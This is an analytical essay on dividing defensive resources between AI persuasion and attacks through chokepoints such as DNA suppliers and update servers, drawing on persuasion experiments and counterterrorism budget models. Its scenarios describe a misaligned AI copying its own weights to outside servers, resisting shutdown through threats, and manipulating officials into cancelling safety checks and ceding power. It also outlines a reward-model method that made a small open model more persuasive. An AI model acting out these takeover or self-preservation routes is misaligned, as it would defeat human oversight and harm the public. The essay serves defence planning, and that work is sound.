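# Dividing defensive effort between AI persuasion and AI attacks that pass through chokepoints

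## Three routes to power and two kinds of defence

Defence against dangerous AI means the measures that governments, companies and other institutions take to stop an AI system, or people using one, from seizing power or causing catastrophic harm. Writers on AI safety often discuss three *routes* to such power or harm: breaking into computers, building weapons (chiefly biological ones) and persuading people. Defenders can protect some routes by guarding a few places, such as the companies that make synthetic DNA. Protection against persuasion depends much more on how well a whole society judges what it hears, and anyone with a safety budget has to decide how much effort to put into it compared with the other two routes.

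The attacker may be a person or a *misaligned AI*, which is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but no better at getting them right. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure did any harm, but the worry is that a far more capable system with an unintended goal would gain power to reach it and resist people who tried to correct it.

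The kind of attacker makes little difference to many defences. Screening DNA orders, for example, can stop either a terrorist or an AI system. The difference is important when an AI company is responsible for the defence and the attacker is its own model.

### The three routes

On the cyber route, the attacker takes control of computers. Suppose an AI that writes software for a large company finds a flaw in the company's network. It copies its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) to rented servers and pays the rent with money stolen from other firms. If its developers switch off the original, the copy keeps running. People already use AI for much of the work of breaking in. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report in which a developer described an attacker who used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion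 and stepped in only at critical decisions.

In the weapons scenario, a small group with little training asks a model how to build a pathogen, orders the genetic material from a commercial supplier, and goes back to the model for advice whenever the laboratory work fails. A misaligned AI could do the same through people it hires, and could threaten to release the pathogen if anyone tried to shut it down. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

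Persuasion can be a route to power without a break-in or a laboratory. Imagine an AI adviser that gives a government excellent advice for two years, until officials trust it more than their own staff. It argues that an outside safety check on its successor is a waste of money, and they cancel the check. During a storm it asks for authority over the power grid, which they grant and nobody takes back. Every step is legal. People could also use AI persuasion to gain power. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario called "Silent Strings", in which an alliance of interest groups spreads a totalitarian ideology using AI-made propaganda, the profits of AI-driven industries, and surveillance systems that it markets to keep control and suppress dissent.

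Not everyone gives persuasion the same weight as the other two routes. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* is about literal defeat, in which AI systems kill, enslave or confine everyone, and it explicitly sets subtle manipulation aside. Martin singles out bioweapons and cyberattacks as the near-term weapons risks and treats persuasion tools as a wild card that is hard to analyse. But Martin says the ratings rest on intuition, and a threat that is hard to analyse may still be large. By contrast, TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* presents persuasion as a takeover scenario in its own right, in which AI relies on communication, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and long-range planning.

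Google has moved towards treating persuasion as a severe risk. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation", a level of capability at which the company would judge that a model needs extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now lists harmful manipulation as a risk of misuse by people, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its thresholds for misalignment cover stealth, a model's awareness of its own situation, and the automation of AI research. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, count persuasion among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control.

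### Persuasion, manipulation and recruitment

*Persuasion* means changing beliefs or actions through communication, including both a doctor's advice and a swindler's pitch. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving reasons they can inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, because manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The paper treats deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, as a type of manipulation, but excludes coercion because it forcibly restricts what a person can choose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, and that its most dangerous forms shape people's judgement without their fully realising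 how or why.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, because it subverts a person's deliberation even when it fails to change their mind. It harms the outcome only if it changes the person's mind in a way that hurts their interests. A defence that looks only for lies and tricks would miss the government adviser in the scenario above, who could do enormous damage without manipulation by giving sound reasons for each small transfer of authority.

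*Recruitment* is persuasion that leads a person to act repeatedly on an AI's behalf. It too can happen without deception. Bengio and colleagues note that as people grow attached to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. A recruit can be more useful to an attacker than a single changed belief, which may yield only one vote or one purchase, because a recruit can rent a laboratory, sign contracts, attend meetings and bring in friends.

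### What makes a chokepoint

A *chokepoint* is a step that an attack must pass through and that few actors control, so guarding it blocks many attacks. A useful chokepoint meets three conditions. The attacker must have no good way round it. The number of actors who control it must be small, since a defender cannot easily organise thousands of guards. And the guard must be able to tell dangerous use from ordinary use, because otherwise the guard can only block everyone or let everyone through.

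*Diffuse defence* is the remaining option when an attack can take many paths and no small group controls them. It works only if many separate people or institutions each become harder to mislead. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone can recognise the danger, though that greatly affects how hard the defence is.

Few real cases fall wholly on one side:

| Case | Must the attack pass through it? | Do few actors control it? | Can the guard tell dangerous use from ordinary use? |
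|---|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | Mostly, if every supplier screens orders | Yes | Often |
| Software update server | Only if the attack travels by update | Yes, usually one company | In part |
| Social media platform | No, though other ways to a mass audience can cost more | Yes | Better for fake accounts than for manipulative messages |
| Chatbot company with a billion users | Yes for its own model, no for anyone else's | Yes, one company | Poorly |
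| Election | No | Not voters' beliefs; the count, yes | Sometimes for false facts, hardly at all for skewed judgement |

The DNA supplier comes closest to the ideal. An attacker who cannot make a pathogen's genetic material must order it. The company can compare the ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. But if one firm in ten skips these checks, an informed attacker will go to that firm, and the checks at the other nine will do little to stop the attack. Google similarly expects some safeguards on AI models to protect society only if all the relevant companies provide a similar level of protection.

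A software update server sends new code to every machine that runs a vendor's product, so an attacker who slips malicious code into an update can reach all of the vendor's customers at once. This makes the server well worth guarding, but attackers have other ways in, such as stolen passwords and unrepaired flaws. Detecting malicious updates is also only partly solved, because a digital signature can prove that an update came from the vendor even if someone tampered with the code before the vendor signed it. The server helps defenders too, since the vendor can use it to repair a flaw on millions of machines overnight, whereas there is no comparable way to correct a false belief.

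Social media platforms have some control over persuasion because attention is scarce. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and cheap AI text does not remove that cost. A determined persuader can still bypass platforms by using email, phone calls or a human volunteer. Platforms are better at checking senders than messages. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that platforms could require some proof of humanity before anyone opens an account. This would hinder swarms of automated accounts but would not stop a real person from posting a manipulative message.

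A chatbot company with a billion users is barely hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in 2025, up from 200 million a year before. Everything such a company's model writes to users passes through computers the company runs, so control over the model's persuasion is concentrated in one company. An attacker can avoid the company by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and removing its safeguards. Nobody can recall such a model after its release. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

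The company would also struggle to know what to block. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins. In experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. A filter that counts such techniques could therefore block clumsy manipulation while letting effective manipulation through. And if the company's own model is misaligned, or its managers are seeking influence, the attacker is already inside the company that is supposed to do the blocking.

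Harmful uses of AI can be hard to recognise in other fields besides persuasion. Bengio and colleagues observe that in cybersecurity, a request that helps an attacker can look just like one that helps a defender, so a model that refuses both leaves the defender worse off. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same problem in biology, where removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder terrorists but would also hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

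An election lies at the diffuse end, because millions of voters make up their minds separately, from sources that no one controls. Bernardi and colleagues treat the initial harm as voters holding false views relevant to the election that they would not otherwise hold. One example they give is wrong information about when and where to vote, which an election office can correct. Another is manipulation that leads voters to weigh the candidates differently than their authentic selves would, and no office can check for that. But an election also has a chokepoint, the relatively few officials who register voters and count ballots. An attacker who wants to change the result without changing minds has to get past them.

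The two kinds of defence differ only in degree, but the difference affects how much a partial defence helps. Screening at nine out of ten DNA suppliers may achieve almost nothing against someone who knows about the tenth. If nine in ten voters become harder to mislead, an attacker loses most of the votes they could have won, although a few votes may be enough in a close race.

The model's developer and the platform are partial chokepoints for persuasion. When the attacker needs one particular decision, the person who makes it is another. A *high-leverage individual* is someone whose single decision can open a chokepoint or change what an institution does, such as the employee who approves DNA orders, the engineer who signs updates, or the minister who can cancel a safety check. For the AI adviser in the scenario, a dozen officials matter more than the whole electorate. They are far easier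 to protect than the public, but the attacker may need to win over only one of them.

Institutions can make persuasion harder. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends employees tailored messages to get into a company's systems. They suggest that very few staff should have access to the most sensitive information, and only with approval from colleagues. The criminal must then mislead several people who can talk to one another. Spear phishing is also an example of how the routes overlap, since the cyberattack begins by persuading somebody.

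### Blocking an attack and recovering from one

Chokepoints and diffuse defences can each stop an attack or limit the damage afterwards. In the sequence Bernardi and colleagues describe, developers build an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can intervene before each of the last three steps. With spear phishing, a company can make its staff's contact details hard to find, which prevents some attempts. It can train staff to recognise fraudulent messages, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that the stolen files are less useful to whoever buys them.

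*Societal resilience* is a society's ability to resist, notice and recover from an attack that got through. Bengio and colleagues also include measures that stop an attack at the outset, such as DNA screening. Bernardi and colleagues use the term for a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of international research priorities, covers societal resilience in its own chapter, separate from the control of AI systems.

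Recovery differs by route. After a biological attack, a government can trace contacts, quarantine the sick and draw on stockpiled vaccines. A company can rebuild its systems from offline backups. Elections can be rerun, though this is an extreme remedy, and Bernardi and colleagues name Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as countries that have done it. These remedies all depend on someone noticing the harm. Hospital staff know by morning that a criminal has encrypted their files, but people whom an AI has manipulated may never find out. A ministry that gradually gave away its authority also has no equivalent of a backup from which to restore it.

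How much defensive effort AI persuasion deserves depends on whether governments, companies and funders do less about it than the danger warrants, and on whether doing more would help. A route to power may receive little money because nobody has found a measure that works against it, in which case a larger budget might add little protection until somebody does. Any rule for dividing a limited budget therefore has to account for how much danger the next sum of money would remove, as well as how large the danger is.

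## How strongly AI persuades, and by what means

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which people rate their opinions before and after a text conversation with a persuader. In these conversations, AI now moves opinions further than the most skilled humans researchers have tested. How much influence this would bring outside an experiment is much less certain.

### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

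*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, putting their plans on record before collecting any data. In three of them, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. The participant then exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a persuader who argued for that position, and rated it again. Software assigned the persuader at random, and nobody told participants whether it was a person or an AI.

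People's answers can shift just because they took part in a study and answered the same question twice. The researchers therefore used an *active control*, a group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how many points higher their listeners ended up than this group.

| Human persuaders | Background | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
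| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

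The debaters chose the issues, the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and the best of them won £1,000. They still trailed the AI by 4.6 points. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit went from 6.0 points to the 4.1 in the table.)

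Slowing the AI down worked better. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and the slowdown changed several things at once, so it does not prove that the number of claims alone caused the differences. But the number of claims tracked persuasion better than the number of words did. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

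In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

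### What makes a model more persuasive

Several of the same researchers had already studied where this ability comes from. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

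Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. But among models that companies had already refined for public release, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, which they assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the gain they predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

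That difference came from *post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large mass of text. The team tried two kinds aimed at persuasion. Training open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment brought no significant gain. The other method used a *reward model*, a second model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points on average.

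The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. A small group could therefore get much of the persuasive effect of a leading company's system from a free model that runs on ordinary equipment. It would still need a reward model, and the researchers built theirs from GPT-4o.

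Instructions are easy to change, and they also affected how persuasive models were. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's values. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Vinci, a former CIA officer, argues in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that AI influence is new because it is both personalised and interactive. The experiments support the importance of interactivity much better than that of personalisation, since conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

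The successful methods led models to make more factual claims, and where they increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. The reward model selected replies for their predicted effect on opinion, which did not favour true claims over equally persuasive false ones. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

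### A defence against facts

Much public training teaches people to notice fakes, which seems to help with images. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The review found that people are becoming harder to fool with AI-made pictures. However, readers often find false text from a language model more credible than the truth. Most of the trials used fixed passages of text, so they provide little evidence about conversation, where AI is more persuasive.

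A polite stream of facts is a problem for diffuse defence, because someone who has learned to look for doctored pictures, fake accounts or emotional bait may find nothing in it to object to. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to. Vinci advises checking information against several sources, but nobody can do that while keeping up a conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. Even a listener who checked every claim might find them all correct and still have heard only one side.

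The experiments don't show why the number of claims matters, and what would help depends on the reason. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular listener. People may instead treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, which public training could at least warn them against. But if they are responding sensibly to each fact, more scepticism would also make them worse at learning from good evidence, including the fact-heavy arguments that can talk people out of conspiracy theories.

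A developer can measure how often its model's political claims are false, and it could limit how many claims the model makes in one reply. AI's tie with humans at human speed suggests that such a limit would remove much of its advantage. But the limit would also make the model less useful for ordinary questions, and it would not bind anyone running an open model on their own computer.

### From changed opinions to influence

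Participants in the laboratory experiments were paid to sit through the conversation, but a persuader elsewhere has to get people's attention first. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the harder one. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with the cost of reaching voters included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Any campaign would want that saving, but it is a smaller advantage than the laboratory results alone might suggest.

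Propagandists face the same obstacle. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that Iranian state propagandists have used the AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. She accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. Distribution is part of the difficulty. In a taz interview, *Falschinformationen vor US-Zwischenwahl*, she explains that the attention a post gets in its first hour determines whether a platform's algorithm shows it to more people.

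The attention argument is much weaker when people come to the AI themselves, for instance to ask a chatbot about politics. A company that wanted to influence its users, or a misaligned model already advising a ministry, would already have an audience.

Participants in the experiments heard only one side of an issue, whereas a voter in a campaign hears both. A minister who talks privately to a single trusted adviser is closer to those conditions than a voter is. If both sides in a campaign use equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

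The effects of persuasion also fade. In September 2026 the researchers contacted their earlier participants again, a step they had not preregistered. Among those who answered, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI still had an advantage, but of only 1.5 points. This fading is a serious limit for a campaign that needs lasting support. It matters less if the aim is a vote or a signature within a day or so, because the decision stands after the opinion has faded.

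A final objection is that opinions are not actions, and earlier work gives this some support by showing that AI's effects on the two can be unrelated. The donation experiment partly answers the objection, because participants gave up real money and the AI outperformed professional canvassers at their own job. But they could give at most £1, which they had just received from the researchers. The experiment answers none of the other objections. Participants were paid to pay attention and heard from no rival persuader. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

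Evidence from real campaigns is limited. Simon describes a study in which conversations with AI during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements did, but researchers arranged those conversations. In a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro said there was little evidence that online influence campaigns had major effects, or that language models were amplifying propaganda. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now.

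This is good evidence that AI is not yet swinging elections on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about private conversations, which leave few public traces and are hard for researchers to sample, and about attempts to win over a handful of officials, which opinion polls would not detect.

### Longer contact, voice and recruitment

All of these experiments tested short conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen an effect. Their participants could return for several sessions, but each session within an experiment dealt with a different issue. Someone who talks to the same AI every day for a year might grow tired of its views or come to rely on them. The researchers also note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows. Their human persuaders had no such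 relationship with participants, though an AI companion might have one with its user.

Nobody has yet repeated the contest between AI and expert humans aloud, so the effect of voice is also unknown. The AI would have to slow to a rate that a listener can follow, and might lose some of the advantage it gets from how much it can say. It might also gain from tone and rapport. Other recent studies found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, so there is no strong reason to expect speech to make the AI much more persuasive.

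Recruitment is the least studied outcome. Giving away 21 pence once is very different from renting a laboratory, passing on a password or defending an AI system against colleagues who want to shut it down. Those acts require recruits to risk or give up something, and usually to keep going after they develop doubts and friends object. The experiments did not test whether people would take such risks or keep acting on the AI's behalf, and it would be hard to test this ethically.

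## How a defender should divide a limited budget

How much a defender should spend against persuasion depends partly on how the attacker responds to the defences. Economists and political scientists studied much the same problem in the years after September 11, 2001, when governments had to choose which buildings, ports and airports to guard against terrorists.

### Threats that react and threats that do not

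Some threats don't change in response to defenses. Strengthening one city's buildings doesn't make an earthquake more likely in another, and a gang that only knows how to steal passwords will keep trying to steal them however well they are protected. Against such threats, a defender should follow the *equal-gains rule*, which is to divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on each route reduces expected loss by the same amount. If a dollar reduced expected loss more on one route than on another, the defender could be safer without spending more by moving money to that route.

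A flexible attacker takes the easiest route, so making a hard route harder achieves nothing. Under the *levelling rule*, the defender should instead spend on the easiest route until another is just as easy, then strengthen both together, and continue until the money runs out. Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist’s Private Information in Government’s Defensive Resource Allocation*, derive a version of this rule for an attacker and a defender who agree on what each target is worth. The defender protects the most valuable target until the attacker would do better to strike the next one, then protects both, and so on. An attack on any protected target would then do the same expected damage, and the least valuable targets may have no protection at all.

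The two rules can lead to very different budgets. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found that a defender facing chance events should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while a defender facing an adversary should spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither answer matched the common practice of dividing money proportionally. Their formulas assume that each unit of money achieves as much as the one before. If each unit achieves less, the equal-gains rule also spreads the money to some extent.

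Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who does not know what the attacker values, and an attacker who sees the defences before picking one location to attack. They found that the defender should sometimes leave a location unprotected, and should sometimes turn down extra protection even when it is free. In an earlier account of the same model, also called *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) explains that a target can be "too secure", because extra protection leaves the defender worse off if it makes attackers turn to something the defender values more.

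### What terrorists did after airports installed metal detectors

The levelling rule is useful only if attackers switch to another route after a defender protects one, which is called *substitution*. The best-known evidence for substitution comes from the metal detectors that American and other airports installed in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. The detectors reduced aircraft hijackings, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, sieges became rarer in the long run and assassinations more common.

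*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorists mainly switched from hijackings to kidnappings, which caused more casualties in the 1970s. Some attackers also got past the detectors with plastic guns, or with bottles of liquid that they said was flammable and threatened to set on fire.

The switch may have been nearly complete. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that kidnappings and other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime, summarises a review of five airport security studies. Hijackings fell by about 6 in each period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no statistically significant change in the total. However, four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so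 they are far from independent. The lack of a statistically significant change also doesn't rule out some change in the total.

It is hard to know how far this applies to AI. A hijacking and a kidnapping require similar people and weapons, and both give the attacker hostages to bargain with. Hacking a bank and persuading a minister have much less in common for a human group, but a single AI model might be good at both, which would make switching easier. But Enders and Sandler found that some types of attack rose and fell together. The metal detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats as well as hijackings, so protecting one route can sometimes make another safer.

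### Ten units of money and two routes

Suppose a defender has 10 units of money to divide between defending against persuasion and defending against attacks through a chokepoint, such as hacking. If the defender spends x units against chokepoint attacks, such an attack succeeds with probability 0.4e^(-0.5x). If it spends y units against persuasion, an attack by persuasion succeeds with probability 0.2e^(-0.1y). Each unit spent therefore cuts the remaining chance of success by about 39% for chokepoint attacks and a little under 10% for persuasion. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and other numbers would give other answers.

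Under the equal-gains rule, the defender compares what a little more money would achieve on each route. If the defender spends x on protecting chokepoints and y on countering persuasion, extra spending lowers the attacker's chance of success at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4e^(-0.5x) per unit on chokepoints and 0.1 × 0.2e^(-0.1y) per unit on persuasion. With a total budget of 10, these rates are equal when 0.6x = 1 + ln 10, so x is about 5.5 and y is about 4.5.

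Under the levelling rule, the defender makes attacks on the two routes equally likely to succeed, so 0.4e^(-0.5x) = 0.2e^(-0.1y). Substituting y = 10 - x gives 0.6x = 1 + ln 2, so x = 2.8 and y = 7.2, and an attack on either route succeeds with probability 0.098.

| Division of the money | Chokepoints / persuasion | Chance of success through chokepoints | Chance of success by persuasion | Attacker who picks the easier route | Expected successes if each route faces one attack regardless |
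|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on chokepoints | 10 / 0 | 0.003 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| In proportion to the starting chances | 6.7 / 3.3 | 0.014 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.158 |
| Equal gains | 5.5 / 4.5 | 0.026 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.153 |
| Levelling | 2.8 / 7.2 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.195 |

Under the levelling rule, most of the money goes to defence against persuasion because that defence is five times less productive. The first 1.4 units go to chokepoints and bring that route down from 0.4 to 0.2, level with persuasion. After that, the defender has to spend five units against persuasion for every unit on chokepoints to keep the two routes level.

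A defender who ignores persuasion does badly against a flexible attacker. Spending ten units on chokepoints makes that route almost impassable, but the attacker still has a 0.2 chance of succeeding by persuasion. Spending 1.4 units would have achieved the same result. Choosing the wrong rule for dividing the budget is a smaller mistake, but it still weakens the defence. The equal-gains division leaves a flexible attacker a 0.128 chance of success, compared with 0.098 under the levelling division. When the threats do not react to the defence, the levelling division allows more successes than necessary.

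### When the money buys almost nothing

Suppose that persuasion defences work only a tenth as well, so that 0.1 becomes 0.01 and each unit removes about 1% of the remaining chance. The levelling rule then puts 8.4 units on persuasion, more than before, but this cuts the chance of a successful persuasion attack only from 0.20 to 0.18. The equal-gains rule would put only 0.8 units on persuasion.

The levelling rule produces this lopsided budget because the defender in the example can spend money only on chokepoints and persuasion. Once attacking through chokepoints is harder than persuasion, spending more on chokepoints doesn't help against an attacker who can switch to persuasion, so even a weak defence against persuasion is a better purchase. A real defender can also pay for research or leave the money unspent. Bier makes the same point about a defender with no fixed budget, who may do best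 to leave every target unprotected if protection costs more than it is worth. A large share for persuasion under the levelling rule therefore doesn't mean the money will do much good.

Defending a whole society may be unproductive. In Bier's model, as the number of similar targets grows, the chance that attackers will choose any one of them shrinks, while the cost of protecting each stays the same. Beyond some number, the defender should protect none of them. She recommends concentrating on the few targets that attackers are most likely to choose, or making attacks costlier. Persuasion does not fit the model exactly, because an AI can address a million people at once, and a defender can reach a million people with a public campaign without paying for each separately. But the argument still favours protecting a few influential officials over an equally expensive attempt to protect everyone.

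### Defences that work on several routes

A *shared defence* lowers an attacker's chance of success on several routes at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes border security, intelligence and counterterrorist operations in its analysis because each can protect every site. Compute control, which limits or monitors access to the chips that train and run AI, could be a shared defence against a misaligned AI.

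In the worked example, once the routes are level, a shared defence is worth buying if it lowers both exponents by more than 1/12 (about 0.083) per unit of money. Without it, the defender has to pay for progress on each route separately. Lowering both exponents by a small amount r then costs r/0.5 on chokepoints plus r/0.1 on persuasion, or 12r in total, so one unit of money lowers each exponent by 1/12.

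The shared defence can be only one-sixth as productive as a specialised chokepoint defence, and slightly less productive than a specialised persuasion defence, and still break even. If its rate were 0.2, the defender could spend 1.4 units equalising the attacker's chance of success across the routes and the rest on the shared defence. That chance would then fall to 0.036, compared with 0.098 under separate defences. More routes lower the break-even rate, because separate defences need spending on each one. Adding a second chokepoint route with a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.071.

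The threshold is the same under the equal-gains rule, so a defender can use the test without knowing whether the attacker will adapt. Most real measures would work better on one route than the other, and the test can allow for this. In the example, a measure is worth buying if its rate on chokepoints plus five times its rate on persuasion exceeds 0.5. A measure with a rate of 0.3 on chokepoints and 0.05 on persuasion would pass. One with a rate of 0.4 on chokepoints and no effect on persuasion would fail, because it is only an inferior chokepoint defence.

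### Attackers who combine routes

Both Bier's model and the levelling rule assume that the attacker makes one attempt. Bier suggests that an attack might use up the attacker's resources or lead to its capture. A misaligned AI would likewise get only one attempt if its developers would shut it down after a failure. An AI with thousands of copies running, or one that nobody can trace, could try hacking and persuasion at the same time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.19 under the levelling division and 0.15 under the equal-gains division. A defender facing an attacker that can use every route at once therefore has a reason to spend less on persuasion than under the levelling rule.

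Other attacks, such as spear phishing, must succeed on several routes in sequence, so the defender can concentrate on whichever route is cheapest to block. If an attack in the example had to succeed on both routes, the defender should put all 10 units on chokepoints. The attack's chance of success would then be about 0.0005, compared with 0.01 under the levelling division.

Several imperfect layers of defence add up to a good one only if an attack has to pass through all of them. Defenders often hope to prevent an AI takeover by combining such layers, since their gaps, like the holes in stacked slices of Swiss cheese, rarely line up. But if winning in one domain is enough for an AI to take over, losing that domain defeats the whole defence, however strong it is elsewhere. For example, excellent network security doesn't help against an AI that gains power entirely through willing officials.

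The single-domain argument is valid, but much depends on whether an AI can succeed through one domain alone. For example, an AI might escape from its training environment, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, and threaten to fire unless people obey. Blocking any one of those steps would stop it. The argument is a reason to look for routes that have no step where blocking it would stop the attack, and to equalise defences across those routes first. It doesn't imply that defence is hopeless or that every route needs the same amount of money.

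### Unequal losses and limited choices

In the worked example, a success does the same damage on either route. If a success by persuasion were twice as harmful, and the attacker also valued it twice as much, the levelling rule would put 8.3 units on persuasion instead of 7.2. If it were half as harmful and half as valuable to the attacker, the rule would put 6.0 units there. But attackers may not share the defender's values. A terrorist may prefer a famous building to a more damaging target, and a misaligned AI might care about the power an attack brings and not at all about the harm.

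When values differ, strengthening one route can backfire in the way Bier describes. If better network security led an attacker to switch from hacking to manipulation, which victims are less likely to notice, society could end up worse off even if there were fewer attacks. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks may be a sign that a defence is working.

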